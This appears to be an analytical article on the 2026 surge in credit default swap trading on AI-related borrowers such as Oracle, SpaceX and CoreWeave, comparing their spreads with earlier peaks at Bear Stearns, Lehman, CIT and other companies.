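These premiums ought to attract more sellers. Goldman Sachs estimates that an investor who sells protection on a typical hyperscaler earns 45 basis points a year more than one who buys its bonds. If enough investors sold protection, the gap would close. But many bond funds have rules that limit their use of derivatives, and a fund that already owns a lot of Oracle and Meta debt has little reason to take on more of the same risk. So many investors who know these companies best are more likely to buy protection than to sell it.

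### How much trading is there?

Traders bought and sold $176 billion of swaps on the ten largest hyperscalers and chip makers in 2026 through late October, up more than eightfold, according to a count by Jigar Patel of Barclays in Business Standard. Other counts cover different companies and periods, so the table converts them all to a weekly rate.

| Who counted | Companies | Period | Average per week |
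|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Oracle | Six weeks to 7 November 2025 | $0.7 billion |
| Barclays | Oracle | January to late October 2026 | $1.1 billion |
| Barclays | Ten, including Oracle | January to late October 2026 | $4.2 billion |
| DTCC | AI and technology companies | April to June 2026 | $3.3 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | Seven | July 2026 | under $2 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | Seven | September 2026 | over $9 billion |

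The DTCC figure comes from the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which keeps records of swap trades. The nearly $650 million that Protos reported as the total for the second quarter is almost certainly a daily average. CNA's *What are credit default swaps and why are investors watching Oracle's?* reports that Oracle's swaps alone averaged $75 million a day in the third quarter of 2025. That comes to nearly $5 billion for the quarter.

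The $650 million figure also fits the other counts if it is a daily average. At that rate, trading in the second quarter totaled about $41 billion. Protos reported 20% growth from the first quarter, which implies about $33 billion for January to March. Subtracting both quarters from Barclays' total leaves roughly $102 billion for the 16 weeks after June. Morgan Stanley's rates account for up to $9 billion of this in July and at least $39 billion in September. If trading continued at September's rate in October, it added about $30 billion, which leaves about $25 billion for August. August's weekly rate would then fall between July's and September's, as expected if trading grew steadily.

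Realtid reported that trading had more than quadrupled since the summer, but it had nearly tripled compared with the second quarter, so July was probably a quiet month.

These totals count trades, not the amount of debt insured. If a fund buys $10 million of protection and sells it a month later, it adds $20 million to the count and leaves nothing insured. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, their financing companies and utilities, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). Even if banks had bought and kept every swap in Barclays' count, they would have insured less than a fifth of that exposure.

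### How one purchase can move a price

Swaps on even large companies sometimes average fewer than ten trades a day, CNA reported. This can be true in a record year. The companies in Barclays' count other than Oracle averaged about $70 million of trading a day each, which is seven trades if a typical trade is for $10 million. Oracle would have had about 23 trades a day on the same assumption.

With so few trades, a single buyer can change the published price. Suppose a dealer is willing to buy protection on a company at 97 basis points and sell it at 103. A bank that has lent to the company buys $50 million of protection to hedge its loan. The dealer would now lose money if the spread rose, so it looks for someone who will sell it the same protection. Nobody will sell at 97, so the dealer raises its prices to 102 and 108. Other dealers raise theirs too, to avoid selling at too low a price.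 The data companies collect the new quotes, and the company's published spread rises to a record.

A rise caused by thin trading should fade if nothing else supports it, because more investors will sell protection at the higher price. Few of the October rises faded for long. Oracle's spread fell after its investor day on 28 October but reached new records within a month. Thin trading therefore explains the size of the daily jumps better than it explains a rise that lasted for months.

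### SpaceX: a new contract and a $40 billion lease

Swaps on SpaceX began trading in late June 2026, when the company raised $25 billion in its first sale of investment-grade bonds. Their starting price is uncertain. The *Financial Times* put it at 110 basis points, but one dealer's quotes had a midpoint of 125.5, according to Mint's *SpaceX credit derivatives start to trade after debut bond sale*. Protection on Intel, a chip maker with similar credit ratings, cost about 64 basis points.

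On 7 October news broke that SpaceX wanted to raise $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips, though the talks were at an early stage and could still have failed. SpaceX's spread rose by as much as 14.5 basis points to about 195.4, according to newmoney's *SpaceX*. Veja's *Apetite por empréstimos da SpaceX, de Elon Musk, acende alerta entre investidores* gave a high of 197.6. SpaceX's bonds fell too. Those due in 2056 yielded 2.38 percentage points more than US Treasuries that day, up from 1.75 when SpaceX sold them in June. Bond investors had therefore also become more worried about SpaceX, so a few unusual swap trades can't explain most of the rise in its swap spread since June.

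SpaceX disclosed the deal in a filing on 26 October. A separate company, managed by the Apollo-backed firm Atlas SP, borrows money to buy the chips and leases them to SpaceX for five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Lenders Reportedly Do Not Want Musk’s $40B AI Chips To Be*. That company's lenders, like the banks behind Oracle's sites, have a reason to buy swaps on the tenant, in this case SpaceX. Some lenders also tried to stop Elon Musk from launching the chips into space, because they could not recover them there after a default.

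By 29 October, SpaceX's spread had reached 266.5 basis points. It rose about 20 points that day, four times as much as Alphabet's, even though Alphabet was the company that had reported disappointing results. In percentage terms the rises were much closer, at about 8% for SpaceX and 6% for Alphabet. When a fall in confidence raises two spreads by a similar percentage, the higher one gains more basis points.

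At a price of 266.5 basis points, SpaceX has about a 20% chance of defaulting within five years, according to the standard formula. That looks high given its accounts. Thomas reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Default Risk Hits Record High* that the company had $89.9 billion of cash and short-term securities and $38 billion of debt at the end of September. It could have repaid the debt and covered the entire $40 billion lease. Fitch kept its rating at BBB+.

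But SpaceX's AI division spent $16.44 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, when its revenue was $7.56 billion. Veja reported that S&P expects the whole company's free cash flow to stay negative until 2029 and could cut SpaceX's rating if the AI business does not earn enough. Buyers of five-year protection are insuring against what SpaceX may borrow during those years as well as what it owes now.

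SpaceX's spread reached 284.3 on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections. Texas had elected a governor who promised to freeze approvals of new data centres, and Democratic control of Congress could bring closer scrutiny of Musk's companies. Protection on the major hyperscalers had become cheaper since the election, so at least part of the rise was specific to SpaceX. Less than two weeks earlier, Musk had warned that lenders had almost entirely cut off companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He argued that SpaceX was safer because of its rocket launches and Starlink satellite internet service.

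### Why the investment-grade index barely moved

The index of default swaps on American investment-grade companies rose from about 51 basis points in mid-July to about 60 in mid-October. Over roughly the same period, Oracle's spread rose from 189 to 288.

Much of the difference arises because the index weights its 125 companies equally, so each contributes less than 1% of the total. If one company's spread rises by 100 basis points, the index rises by about 0.8 basis points. If the spreads of seven technology companies each rise by 60, it rises by about 3.4. An investor who looked only at the index could miss a crisis at several of the country's largest borrowers.

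Most other companies were also in good condition. According to a summary of the Federal Reserve's November financial stability report by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, the extra yield on investment-grade bonds had changed little since the spring and was still below its long-term median, while the extra yield on junk bonds had risen slightly. On 19 November junk bonds yielded 3.44 percentage points more than Treasuries, compared with 6 to 10 points in the recession that followed the dot-com boom, according to CME Group's *Could Equities Shakeout Widen Remarkably Narrow Credit Spreads?*

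Trading between the two markets may have widened the gap. A hedge fund that expects trouble at Oracle but not in the wider economy can buy protection on Oracle and pay for it by selling protection on the index. This raises the price of protection on Oracle and lowers the price on the index. World Journal reported that more index swaps traded in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025, but that total includes buyers as well as sellers and doesn't show how common this trade was.

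The index does respond to AI news that could affect the whole economy. On 23 November, when Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia, it fell by as much as 3.7 basis points to 61.4, its biggest drop within a day since April, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Fear Gauge Drops as Huang’s Return Boosts AI Hopes*. Omni's *AI-oron driver upp priset på kreditskydd* reported that by 25 November the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave had reached new records.

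Lenders' first reaction to Huang's departure helps explain how the two could move apart. Technology companies' bonds rose and their default insurance became cheaper, because traders thought Nvidia might borrow less and guarantee fewer of its customers' debts. Then investors began to worry that AI projects would slow down. Huang's return reduced that worry, which was good for the economy and the index, but it also made AI companies more likely to keep borrowing, which was bad for existing holders of their debt.

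### Does dearer protection raise borrowing costs?

SpaceX sold its ten-year notes in June at a yield 1.4 percentage points above Treasuries. An investor who insured them at the dealer's midpoint of about 1.26 points would have kept a little of that extra yield, although five-year swaps cover only half the life of the notes. By 29 October insurance cost almost 2.7 points, more than the extra yield. An investor who hadn't yet bought it could pay that price, keep the notes uninsured, or sell them.

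Sales of a company's existing bonds raise their yield. New bonds then have to offer a similar yield, because investors won't buy them at 7% if the old ones yield 8%. Higher interest costs weaken the company, which can increase demand for protection again. Dealers that have sold protection can add to the pressure by borrowing the company's bonds and selling them, so that they profit if the price falls.

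SpaceX's chip deal exposed it directly to these price changes, because the rate on its lease depended on conditions when the debt was sold. Investors bought more than $30 billion of the debt on 19 November, including $25 billion of investment-grade bonds that reportedly yielded about 8.3%. Each extra percentage point of interest on $30 billion costs about $300 million a year.

Some borrowers also seem to have changed their plans, including CoreWeave, which halted new unsecured debt. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports, without naming them, that other companies shelved planned bond sales after the sell-off and that some lenders became reluctant to take on more AI debt. Wells Fargo warned in November that technology companies' borrowing was starting to strain demand for corporate bonds.

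It is much harder to tell whether the swaps caused any of this. Bad news moves swaps and bonds together, as on 7 October, when SpaceX's spread and bond yields rose after the same report. Swaps often move first because they can be easier to trade, but bonds might have fallen just as far without the swaps. Such a small market can also produce a false alarm, which some European regulators suspected when Deutsche Bank's shares fell in March 2023.

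So far, this has affected the price of credit for the larger companies more than its availability. Oracle had no trouble finding buyers for its November bonds, and PIMCO alone committed $4 billion to SpaceX's chip deal. Even CoreWeave could still borrow against its chips.

### What central banks said

In the autumn, central banks worried most that trouble at one AI company would spread to others through shared lenders, leases and guarantees. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warned that problems at individual companies could affect the financing of similar projects, and some private credit funds had already become more selective about AI deals.

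The Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Federal Reserve figures for seven large technology companies come to a similar total for the second quarter: less than $1 trillion of debt, almost $1 trillion of leases that had not started, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and other contracts.

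The two central banks' estimates of new borrowing differ more. The Bank expected hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reported the Fed's finding that borrowing for advanced computing had reached $680 billion by October and made up nearly a third of investment-grade corporate debt sales. The Fed's share is higher mainly because the Fed counts more kinds of AI borrower and leaves out bonds sold by banks and other financial companies.

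The Fed thought large companies that guarantee smaller ones' debts could absorb losses that would otherwise reach lenders, but could also lose far more than their balance sheets suggest. The New York Fed surveyed 23 people in September and October, and 20 of them (87%) named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring.

The Bank of England also argued that AI borrowing may be raising interest rates around the world, because it adds so much to demand for capital. If so, companies and governments with no connection to AI are paying more to borrow, even though the price of insuring most companies' debt has hardly changed.

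The Bank of England said that hedge funds had amplified recent price moves by reducing their borrowing, but that the effects on other markets had been limited. Neither central bank described a crisis. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had seen the same pattern in July, when chip shares fell and some investors who had borrowed heavily had to sell, according to ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*.

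Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in November that a reversal in AI investment could lead to forced sales by hedge funds and other heavily indebted investors. Yicai reported that hedge funds' borrowing is at its highest since the Fed's data begin in 2013. Because hedge funds also sell default protection, a rush to reduce their debts could leave fewer sellers and force some funds to buy protection back.

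## What followed earlier peaks in default insurance

Before the AI boom, the cost of insuring Oracle's debt peaked at 198 basis points, in December 2008. Assuming the usual 40% recovery rate, that price implied about a 15% chance of default within five years. Oracle kept paying its bondholders, and its spread didn't close above the old peak until March 2026, according to Parkiet's *Koszt pięcioletniej ochrony długu Oracle przed niewypłacalnością najwyższy w historii*. This one case proves little, because a company with a 15% chance of default usually doesn't default. Other borrowers whose spreads reached records in 2008 and 2009 fared very differently.

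### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

Protection on Bear Stearns, an American investment bank, cost 150 to 165 basis points in August 2007, on the day S&P changed its outlook on the bank to negative, according to Dow Jones' *Bear Stearns CDS Soar After S&P Changes Outlook To Neg*. Seven months later the bank collapsed within a week. It had about $18 billion in cash at the start of that week, Vanity Fair reported. Samuel Molinaro, its finance chief, later said it had expected to report a profit for the quarter, according to HousingWire's *Former Bear Stearns staffers tell crisis panel rumors brought down firm*. But rumours spread that it was short of cash, and clients began withdrawing their money.

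On Thursday 13 March 2008, the spread on Bear Stearns credit default swaps rose from 580 basis points to 700 while the bank was still denying the rumours, Aubin reported in *Bear Stearns credit default swaps rise 120 bps*. The next day the Federal Reserve arranged a loan so that the bank could pay what it owed that day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC*. Over the weekend, JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns.

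Sellers of protection paid nothing, because JPMorgan took on most of Bear Stearns' debts. Some hedge funds had sold protection at around 1,000 basis points and bought it back once the price fell. They also bought Bear Stearns shares to vote for the merger, according to GlobalCapital's *Bear Stearns Protection Sellers Scoop Up Shares To Protect Plays*. The spread had fallen to 330 basis points by 24 March, according to *JP Morgan CDS exposure may top $10trn notional*. A fund that sold $10 million of protection at 1,000 and closed the position at 330 would have made about $2.7 million.

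Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, never became as expensive to insure before it failed. When it declared a $2.9 billion loss in June 2008, its spread was 220 basis points, 80 below the previous week's high. GlobalCapital's *Credit Through the Looking-Glass* asked why credit investors were so blasé. In early September the spread was 327.5, according to *more banks closure are in showing* (2008), 5.5 basis points above Oracle's 322 in October 2026.

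*Overview*, a review by Fender and Gyntelberg for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports that a large Asian investor pulled out of talks to put money into Lehman on 9 September 2008. The spread on Lehman's default insurance closed at 540 basis points on Thursday 11 September and reached 650 by the middle of the next morning, according to an internal update from the New York Fed (2008). It peaked at 790. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September.

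The price of insuring Lehman's debt in early September 2008 implied about a 5% chance of default within a year. The price was also based on too small a loss for creditors. The standard assumption is that they lose 60 cents on the dollar, but the October auction valued Lehman's bonds at 8.625 cents, so sellers of protection owed 91.375 cents, according to Harrington and Unmack's *Lehman Credit-Swap Auction Sets Payout of 91.38 Cents on Dollar*. A buyer of $10 million of protection collected about $9.1 million after paying premiums for a few days.

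Many people feared that the sellers of default insurance on Lehman wouldn't be able to pay. A strategist at BNP Paribas estimated that they might owe more than $270 billion. The contracts turned out to total $72 billion, and Fender and Gyntelberg reported that only $5.2 billion changed hands, because most dealers and funds had bought about as much protection as they had sold.

### Borrowers that passed 1,000 basis points

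Protection on several other companies rose to about the price of CoreWeave's, or higher. Once default looks likely, dealers usually quote a large upfront payment plus 5% a year.

| Borrower | Date | Price of protection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIT, a lender to small businesses | March 2008 | 16% upfront plus 5% a year | Bankrupt in November 2009 |
| Bear Stearns | March 2008 | About 1,000 basis points | JPMorgan bought it with government help |
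| AIG, an insurer | September 2008 | 49% upfront plus 5% a year | Government rescue |
| Washington Mutual, a savings bank | September 2008 | 6,055 basis points | Regulators seized the bank and its parent went bankrupt |
| Morgan Stanley | Autumn 2008 | Above 1,000 basis points | Survived with government capital |
| General Electric's finance arm | March 2009 | About 1,000 basis points | Survived with government guarantees on new bonds |
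| General Motors | Early 2009 | Large upfront payment | Bankrupt in June 2009 |
| Ford | Early 2009 | Large upfront payment | Survived |

Three of the eight companies went bankrupt, but these are famous cases from one crisis, so that share isn't a default rate. Governments helped four of the five survivors. AIG's price is from the day of its rescue, when *Lehman collapse spurs call for credit clearinghouse* in The Financial Express reported it as a record. Without government money, AIG would almost certainly have defaulted. A high spread in 2008 could therefore accurately reflect how much trouble a company was in even if it never defaulted. CoreWeave's lenders can't count on similar government help.

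Ford survived without a government bailout of the parent company, unlike General Motors. In late 2006 it had borrowed about $23 billion against most of its assets, so it had cash when car sales collapsed. Oracle also built up cash when it raised $20 billion within days in November 2026, but it paid a high price, whereas Ford had borrowed before lenders became worried.

Ford's creditors still took losses. In April 2009 the company retired $9.9 billion of debt by offering cash and shares worth far less than the debt's face value. Creditors accepted voluntarily, and the deal triggered no payout on standard American default swaps.

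The price of protection on CIT was the closest to CoreWeave's. In March 2008, $10 million of protection on CIT cost $1.6 million upfront and $500,000 a year. In October 2026, the same amount of protection on CoreWeave cost $1.82 million upfront and the same $500,000 a year. CIT survived another 20 months, with the help of $2.3 billion from the government, before it filed for bankruptcy.

The buyer of protection on CIT was right about the default but made little money from it. The auction valued CIT's bonds at about 68 cents on the dollar, so $10 million of protection paid about $3.2 million, and the buyer had already spent about $2.4 million on it. A buyer of CoreWeave protection could also make little money if the company fails after a year or two and its bonds are worth more than expected.

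Default insurance gave more warning of Washington Mutual's failure than of Lehman's. The bank's spread set a record of 700 basis points in March 2008 and stood at 1,772.5 on the Monday of the week regulators closed it, according to *Bailout saga pushes CDS spreads ever wider*. By Thursday it was above 6,000, but most of that last rise came too late to help anyone who had not already bought protection.

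### Credit Suisse and Deutsche Bank

In mid-March 2023, one-year default insurance on Credit Suisse's debt cost roughly 1,000 basis points. Short-term insurance usually costs less per year than long-term insurance, so a price that high for a single year meant traders feared an imminent failure. On 19 March, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over the bank.

The buyers correctly expected the collapse but were not paid. The takeover protected holders of ordinary senior bonds, but regulators wrote off about 16 billion Swiss francs of riskier bonds designed to absorb losses in a crisis. Some investors argued that this should count as a credit event, but the committee that rules on such questions disagreed in May 2023. Similarly, if a stronger company bought CoreWeave and took on its bonds, the value of protection would collapse.

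The jump in Deutsche Bank's spread in March 2023 was a false alarm. The spread rose from 142 basis points to more than 220 in two days, and the bank's shares fell sharply on Friday 24 March. The bank was profitable, and it neither defaulted nor needed a rescue. Regulators later examined whether a single trade of about €5 million in its default swaps had caused the panic. The spread fell back over the following weeks, whereas Oracle's has stayed high for months.

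### How often do borrowers actually default?

Individual cases can't show whether default insurance is usually too expensive. Hull, Predescu and White (2005), in *Bond Prices, Default Probabilities and Risk Premiums*, compared the default rates implied by bond prices with companies' actual default rates. They used bond yields from December 1996 to July 2004 and Moody's default records from 1970 to 2003. The table gives their results, using S&P's names for the ratings. The last column gives approximate long-run averages from S&P's default studies, which begin in 1981.

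| Rating | Implied default rate per year | Actual default rate per year | Implied divided by actual | Defaults within five years (S&P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.78% | 0.06% | 13.0 | 0.3% |
| A | 1.28% | 0.13% | 9.8 | 0.4% |
| BBB | 2.38% | 0.47% | 5.1 | 1.5% |
| BB | 5.07% | 2.40% | 2.1 | 6% |
| B | 9.02% | 7.49% | 1.2 | 17% |

Bond prices overstated the risk of default at every rating, and by far the most for the safest companies. An AA-rated company hardly ever defaults, so nearly all the extra yield on its bonds pays investors for something other than default losses. Those losses account for most of the extra yield on B-rated companies' bonds.

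Hull and his colleagues thought the main reason was that companies default in clusters, so an investor who owns hundreds of bonds can still lose money on many of them in the same recession. Corporate bonds are also harder to trade than government debt, and no investor can own enough of them to remove the risk of a few large losses.

This premium changes over time. BIS (2008) compared implied and estimated default rates for companies rated BBB and below, and found that the price of bearing credit risk was very high in early 2008 and fell markedly after the rescue of Bear Stearns. At about that time, Deutsche Bank calculated that A-rated companies' bonds implied a default rate of 15%, according to AsianInvestor's *Bond managers expect government bailout*. S&P's long-run five-year rate is less than 0.5%. Lehman was rated A when it failed, but very few other A-rated companies failed.

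In *Corporate Yield Spreads: Default Risk or Liquidity?*, Longstaff, Mithal and Neis (2005) studied 68 companies using data from March 2001 to October 2002. They used default swap prices to measure how much of each bond's extra yield over US Treasuries came from default risk. The share was 51% for companies rated AAA or AA, 56% for A, 71% for BBB and 83% for BB. The rest was mostly related to how easily investors could trade the bonds.

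These shares don't show how much of a default swap's price is expected loss, because the study treats the whole price, including the seller's reward, as default risk. The study also found that swaps on these companies cost less than the extra yield on their bonds, but Goldman Sachs found the reverse for hyperscalers in 2026. When a swap costs more than the bond's extra yield, its price is an even less reliable measure of the chance of default than usual.

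### Do default swaps give early warning?

Default swaps often move before credit ratings do. Hull, Predescu and White (2004), in *The Relationship Between Credit Default Swap Spreads, Bond Yields, and Credit Rating Announcements*, found that about 43% of Moody's downgrades came from the quarter of cases in which spreads had risen the most beforehand. If spreads gave no warning, the figure would have been 25%. But more than half of the downgrades came without an especially large rise. Meta fits the pattern, since its spread reached a record eight days before S&P changed the company's outlook to negative, though the swap market and S&P may both have been responding to Meta's published accounts.

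The evidence on share prices is more mixed. *Insider Trading in Credit Derivatives* (Acharya and Johnson, 2007) found that default swap prices sometimes reflected bad news before share prices did, especially when a company had borrowed from many banks. Banks learn about their customers' troubles early and can buy protection. This could apply to Oracle, whose data centres depend on loans from dozens of banks. But *Are Credit Default Swaps a Sideshow?* (Hilscher, Pollet and Wilson, 2015) found that share prices generally moved before default swap prices, not the reverse. It attributed this to informed investors mostly trading shares, which are cheaper to buy and sell.

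A record cost for default swaps is therefore more likely to be an early sign of a downgrade than news to shareholders. In October 2026, shares and bonds were already falling when most of the records were set.

### Borrowers near 1,000, 300 and 100 basis points

Dividing a spread's implied default rate by the ratios Hull and his colleagues found gives a rough estimate of the real risk. The ratios come from bonds in an earlier period, so the results show only the likely scale of that risk.

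| Borrower and spread | Chance of default within five years by the standard formula | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, 1,000 basis points | 57% | 29% to 50% |
| Oracle, 288 basis points | 21% | 5% to 11% |
| Meta, 104 basis points | 8% | 0.7% to 1.7% |

The higher estimate for CoreWeave uses the ratio of 1.2 for B-rated companies. In S&P's records, B-rated companies defaulted only about half as often as in the older Moody's data. Using S&P's figure raises the ratio to about 2.4 and lowers the estimate to 29%. That is still well above the 17% average for CoreWeave's rating, so history supports treating a price above 1,000 basis points as a serious warning of default, though not as evidence that default is the most likely outcome.

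Oracle's range depends on whether its bonds behave like those of other BBB-rated companies or like those of BB-rated companies, which have similar prices. Either way, Oracle would be several times more likely to default than an average BBB-rated company, but would still most likely survive.

Banks whose spreads reached this level in 2008 and 2009 had different outcomes. Lehman failed within two weeks of trading near 330. In March 2009, when investors feared the government would nationalise Bank of America and Citigroup, their spreads were 330 and 559, according to *CDSs referencing US banks widen*. By September they had fallen to 113 and 177.5, according to *CDSs on US financials tighten*. Bank of America repaid its $45 billion of government support that December, according to GlobalCapital's *One Year Ago In Derivatives Week*.

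Companies whose default insurance cost about 100 basis points a year have rarely defaulted within five years. GlobalCapital's *JPMorgan Spreads Widen On Handful Of Concerns* reported that JPMorgan's spread rose from 70 to as much as 110 in July 2002, after the telecoms company WorldCom went bankrupt and a congressional inquiry accused JPMorgan of helping the energy company Enron hide its debts. Six years later, JPMorgan was strong enough to buy Bear Stearns, whose spread had been only slightly above 100 in the summer before its collapse. A moderate spread is a less reliable sign of safety when a borrower, like Bear Stearns, has to renew debts every day.

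All three estimates could be too low if the AI boom ends badly. Average default rates combine many industries and years, while these companies all depend on demand for AI. Telecoms companies also built their networks largely with debt, and after that boom ended, many of them failed within about two years of each other.

### Is Oracle like Bear Stearns?

As Oracle's spread approached 300 basis points, Andreas Lipkow of the broker CMC Markets compared it with those of American banks in September and October 2008, according to wallstreet-online's *Platzt der große KI-Traum?*. The article describes the comparison as worrying but notes that Morgan Stanley recovered after its spread passed 1,000 basis points. It deliberately concentrates on banks that recovered, which makes the record look better than it was. Those banks could also borrow from a central bank and received capital from the government.

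The larger problem with the comparison is that the companies borrowed differently. Bear Stearns relied on repo loans, which are short-term, often overnight, and secured on bonds and other securities. A nervous lender can refuse to renew an overnight loan the next morning. Through the autumn of 2007, repo lenders asked Bear Stearns for more collateral and higher interest. Later, the lenders, hedge fund customers and trading partners all pulled out within a week, according to the FCIC, the official US inquiry into the crisis.

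A bank can fail this way even if its assets are worth more than its debts. Barry Zubrow, JPMorgan's chief risk officer, told the inquiry that Lehman had been solvent "from a pure accounting standpoint", although it relied heavily on short-term financing. Lehman couldn't sell its property and other assets quickly enough, or at their stated value, to repay everyone who wanted their money back.

Oracle's bondholders can't ask for their money early just because they are nervous. They can sell their bonds to someone else, which lowers the price but takes no cash out of Oracle.

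If Oracle could no longer borrow or sell shares, received no more large prepayments, and kept spending as quickly as it did over the summer, it would use up about $16.8 billion a quarter. It had $36.4 billion of cash at the end of August and raised another $20 billion in November. After repaying the $7.6 billion of debt due within a year, it would have enough left to last between eight and nine months. Oracle could make the money last longer by ordering fewer chips or delaying data centres, whereas Bear Stearns could not delay repaying its overnight loans.

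But a company with years left on its bonds can fail quickly if it needs new money and lenders stop trusting its accounts. WorldCom sold $11.9 billion of bonds in May 2001, then one of the largest corporate bond sales ever, and went bankrupt 14 months later. Both main rating agencies still rated it investment grade at the start of May 2002. Its revenue had disappointed, its banks were reluctant to lend more, and it then admitted to a huge accounting fraud. Nobody has accused Oracle of falsifying its profits.

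CIT is probably a better guide than Bear Stearns to how a crisis at Oracle or CoreWeave might develop. CIT lost access to cheap borrowing, drew on its reserves and looked for new money for well over a year before it failed. Lenders to a company in that position would see several sets of quarterly accounts before a default, and the company would have time to cut spending, sell assets or find a buyer.
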